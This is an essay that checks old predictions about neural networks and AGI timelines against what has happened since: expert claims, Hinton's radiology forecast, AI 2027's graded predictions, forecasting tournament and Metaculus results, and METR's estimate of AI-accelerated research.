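In *Thoughts on short timelines*, Baumann proposed treating the number of people who believe in early AGI as some evidence of whether they are right, without first having to prove that each one is biased. Some people will believe in early AGI even if the belief is false, as in past waves of enthusiasm, and a few stubborn professors will deny it until the end even if it is true. He therefore compared the number of believers with the number one would expect in each case. In late 2018 he thought there were clearly fewer than if the belief were true, and perhaps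 somewhat more than if it were false.

Those answers may be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that if AGI is not near, there is a 60% chance that few experts believe it is near, a 30% chance that a moderate number do and a 10% chance that many do. If it is near, the chances are 10%, 30% and 60%. A moderate number is equally likely in both cases, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind, even though it is more than one would expect if AGI is not near and fewer than one would expect if it is. Baumann's own estimate of at most a 1 to 2% chance of AGI within ten years depended much more on what he saw as a lack of ground-breaking results.

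There are many more believers in 2026. With the same numbers, finding many believers would raise an estimate of 20% to 60%. But far more people now work for companies that profit from the belief, so it would be less surprising to find many believers even if the belief were false. If the chance of finding many believers in a false forecast rises from 10% to 40%, the estimate goes up only to about 27%. The charge of commercial interest can at most weaken the popularity of early dates as evidence. It can't make those dates less likely than they were before anyone counted the believers. A better estimate would require knowing how many believers a false forecast usually attracts, and the obvious place to look is the history of earlier predictions.

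## How earlier predictions turned out

People on both sides have made predictions about neural networks that are now old enough to check. Judging them fairly means applying the same questions to every prediction: what the person said would happen, by when, what did happen, and whether that outcome was more likely under one view of neural networks than under the other.

A prediction with several parts should count as right only if every part came true. The investor Nathan Benaich follows this rule when he grades the predictions in his annual State of AI Report. Of the ten he made in 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Benaich's latest list, from October 2026, ends with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade this prediction.

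### What the doubters said

In *The Unreasonable Reputation of Neural Networks*, Hewitt listed things people do that neural networks had never done: plan towards new goals, work out what others want by watching how they act, learn structured theories of the world, invent experiments to test those theories, and recognise a new kind of object from one example. The list described research as of January 2016 and set no date for future progress, so it was not strictly a prediction. But he wrote that the usual way of training networks "is not, itself, the stuff of thought", which suggests that he expected these limits to last.

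The last item on Hewitt's list was the first that neural networks achieved. In June 2016 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind gave a network one example each of 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters, and it matched new drawings to the right character about 94% of the time. It had trained on 1,200 other characters. Astra has since worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by trying things, which takes planning, theories and experiments, at least on a small scale. Judging by Astra's results on questions about everyday scenes, inferring what people want is the weakest item. Hewitt's list was accurate when he wrote it, but it would be hard to defend now.

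In February 2017, Constantin claimed that any AGI within about a hundred years would need a conceptual breakthrough. Nobody can yet say whether she was right, but her claim is better than most of its kind because she said in advance what she meant by a breakthrough. She counted neural networks themselves and backpropagation as major advances, and new types of network, such as the convolutional network, as minor ones.

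The transformer, which appeared four months later, is a type of network, so it counts as a minor advance on her scale, even though language models depend on it. Training models to reason is harder to classify because it isn't a network design. But the reinforcement learning behind it is decades old, and DeepSeek used a simplified version of an existing algorithm, so it would be odd to rank it with backpropagation. The best candidate for a major advance may be the discovery that a network trained only to predict text also learns translation, arithmetic and programming. This discovery took no new mathematics, but it changed what researchers thought networks could do.

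Constantin will probably have been wrong by her own scale if AGI develops from present models without any bigger advance than this, but she may be right if it needs a new way of learning on the job. She also thought it very unlikely that AGI would arrive without even minor advances. That has held up so far, since today's models are not just larger versions of the networks of 2016.

In *Thoughts on short timelines*, Baumann put the chance of AGI within ten years, by late 2028, at no more than 1 to 2%. He was arguing against people who said 10%. If nobody has built an AGI by then, that will be only weak evidence for Baumann's estimate, because both sides thought this was the likely outcome. An estimate of 2% implies a 98% chance of no AGI and an estimate of 10% implies a 90% chance, so the result would favour Baumann by a ratio of only 1.09. If somebody has built one, that would favour his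 opponents by a ratio of 5.

His reasons are easier to check than his number. He thought that if AGI were close, ground-breaking results would be arriving all the time. His example of such a result was transfer from one game to many, which language models have since come close to achieving. He also doubted that growing interest could speed up progress by orders of magnitude, since money can't quickly produce more talented researchers. He mentioned an argument that interest in AI was about to decline, but it has since grown enormously. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

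By Baumann's own test, 2026 looks much more like a world close to AGI than 2018 did. But his preferred definition of AGI required machines working on their own to contribute at least half of the world economy. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, says AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. An estimate of 1 to 2% still looks reasonable under Baumann's definition.

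### What the commenters on his post said

Matthew gave AGI at least a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and at least a 40% chance by 2040. He defined AGI by performance on precisely specified tasks. He also offered to bet on narrower results within a decade, including news articles that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's, school mathematics, and a robotic hand as skilful as a small animal's.

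The articles came first, in 2020, when OpenAI's researchers found that people could tell GPT-3's short news stories from real ones only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For mathematics, Matthew linked to a 2019 DeepMind test on which the best network answered 14 of 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The result for the robotic hand is less clear, because the one OpenAI built could solve a Rubik's Cube in October 2019 but managed the hardest scrambles only a fifth of the time, and Matthew never said how to compare a robot with a small animal.

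He had given up his early date before most of this happened. Seven months after the forecast, he wrote that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that 75 years or more was plausible. Judging by the software he mentions, he wrote this in early 2020, shortly before GPT-3. One of his reasons, which Baumann also gave, was that a world close to AGI would be full of obvious breakthroughs. In the same comment, he described a way that much larger networks might become very powerful, but advised readers not to put much weight on such speculation.

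Brian had said that an AI able to learn Atari games in roughly as many tries as a person would be extremely impressive, and a sign that AGI was nearer than he thought. About two and a half years later, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) presented such a system, EfficientZero. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1, EfficientZero's median score was 1.16 after two hours on each game, about as much practice as the tester had. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player had a median of 0.96 on the same games after 500 times as much play.

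Brian's wording leaves some room for doubt. The program beat the tester on only 14 of the 26 games, and it went over its stored experience repeatedly, so it needed few tries but a lot of computation. Later work went further. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues subtitled a paper "Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency", and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot.

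So the sign appeared, but few people took it as one. The language models that did change people's minds came from a different line of research and remained poor at unfamiliar games for years. Brian had picked a real weakness of 2019 programs, but fixing it didn't bring researchers noticeably closer to a system that could do an executive's job.

### What the optimists said

The optimists' most famous failed prediction came in 2016, when Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". A decade later, radiologists are still in demand, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. Reports differ on the deadline he gave, but even the longer one has now passed. Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026) says he expected radiologists to stop reading scans within about five years. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*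 (2026) dates the remark to November 2016 and says he gave deep learning five or ten years to do the job better than radiologists.

Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview quoted in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall. He said that when AI makes it cheaper to read scans, hospitals order more of them, so they don't need fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all day interpreting scans, whereas most radiologists also do other things, such as discussing treatment with patients. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and he says regulators have approved about a hundred systems for interpreting them.

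He was therefore closer to right about networks than about radiologists. His prediction failed mainly at the step from a task to a whole job, which Brian had doubted. The failure is a good reason to distrust similar forecasts about other jobs, but weak evidence that networks can't learn to read scans.

Forecasts of self-driving cars were too early, but people who concluded from this that the cars would never arrive were also wrong. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. A month later Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. The cars could handle ordinary traffic fairly early, but they also had to cope with rare situations for which there is little data, as Chollet would have expected. By the spring of 2025,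 Waymo's driverless taxis were making more than 250,000 paid trips a week in a few American cities.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. That October he claimed that this had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says only that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as missed. If he meant programmers in general, he was wrong, though probably by much less than Hinton was. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what the heads of AI companies say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18.

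### A scenario that its authors graded

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might take over its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because they also gave some probability to much later dates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, checked its predictions for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated a pace of progress for each measurable prediction. For example, if the scenario has companies reaching some figure after six months and they take nine, progress is at 67% of the predicted pace. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026.

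Scores on software tests rose more slowly than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. For the length of tasks AI can do, the result depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model.

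Events moved at two thirds or three quarters of the speed the scenario predicted, which makes it a better forecast than most, considering how extreme it seemed in April 2025. But these results cover only the early, less dramatic part of the scenario, and a sceptic could have agreed with nearly all of that part while still rejecting the ending.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since moved their dates in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, partly because one new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their method of forecasting from task lengths had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task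 would be enough.

### What groups of forecasters said

People remember individual predictions because they were bold or because they failed, so groups that answer a fixed list of questions give a fairer picture. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a large tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%.

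The institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025. Most of the forecasts below come from him or the other panellists:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
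| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed it |

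The last row, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, may be the worst miss on the list. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one. Checking the solution could take years. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

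Todd has a public position to defend, but other people chose the panel's questions before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. That doesn't show that the same expert's date for AGI, 2050, is too late by a similar margin. A date for AGI depends on how abilities turn into work as well as on test scores, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and jobs.

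On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date of AGI moved later during a year in which AI did much better than expected on tests. At the end of August 2025, the median answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027, 20 months away. By late July 2026, it was 23 August 2028, 25 months away.

The passing of time could explain nearly all of the forecasters' apparent loss of confidence. In August 2025 they had given a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026, 50% to dates before 19 April 2027 and 75% to dates before 5 June 2030. When January passed without such a system, the dates in the first 25% were ruled out. The new median is the date that splits the remaining 75% in half, which is where the old forecast reached 62.5%. If the probability was spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, that date was in November 2028. Forecasters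 who had learned only that it hadn't happened yet would have moved their median about as far as these did.

The question also has an odd set of requirements for a single system, including passing a certain kind of Turing test and learning to play Montezuma's Revenge, and companies have little reason to arrange this. The median forecast on a harder Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. In July, the median was October 2032.

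Forecasters may even have underestimated AI at forecasting. Superforecasters expected AI to beat their record on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched that record, and in September an AI won a seasonal contest on Metaculus for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human record dates from 2024, so the AI systems weren't compared with people's current forecasts. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

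### Why both sides can claim the record

People who think AI forecasts are mostly hype can cite AI Forecast Ledger, where four of the five settled predictions failed. The failures were Hinton's and Amodei's predictions, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. People who think the doubters were wrong can cite Todd's list. The anonymous people who run the Ledger say they log the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be about jobs and superhuman minds, while the panels mostly answered questions about test scores. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on well-defined tests and overestimated how soon it would replace people in whole jobs.

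On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

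METR estimates that help from AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that, if this is right, progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given this a chance of under 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high, or forecasters with some of the earliest AGI dates in the field were too cautious.

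Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates of AI's abilities have been too high. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the tasks their own researchers give it. From these data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and the original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

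Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's test uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That would reduce OpenAI's factor of 33 to about three, which is still a large error. The rest probably comes from real tasks being vaguer and messier than test questions. But Naam's figures don't contradict METR's. A research group could work much faster with a system that reliably does thousands of short tasks, even if it can't be trusted with a long one.

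None of this separates the two views of neural networks very well. Anyone who thought networks would soon stop improving was wrong, but Byrnes never disputed that test scores would keep rising with computation, and he still thinks language models will fall short of superintelligence. A better test would be a forecast about a whole job, with a date and a definition, and Lifland and colleagues have now made one. They expect that some time in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI company would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
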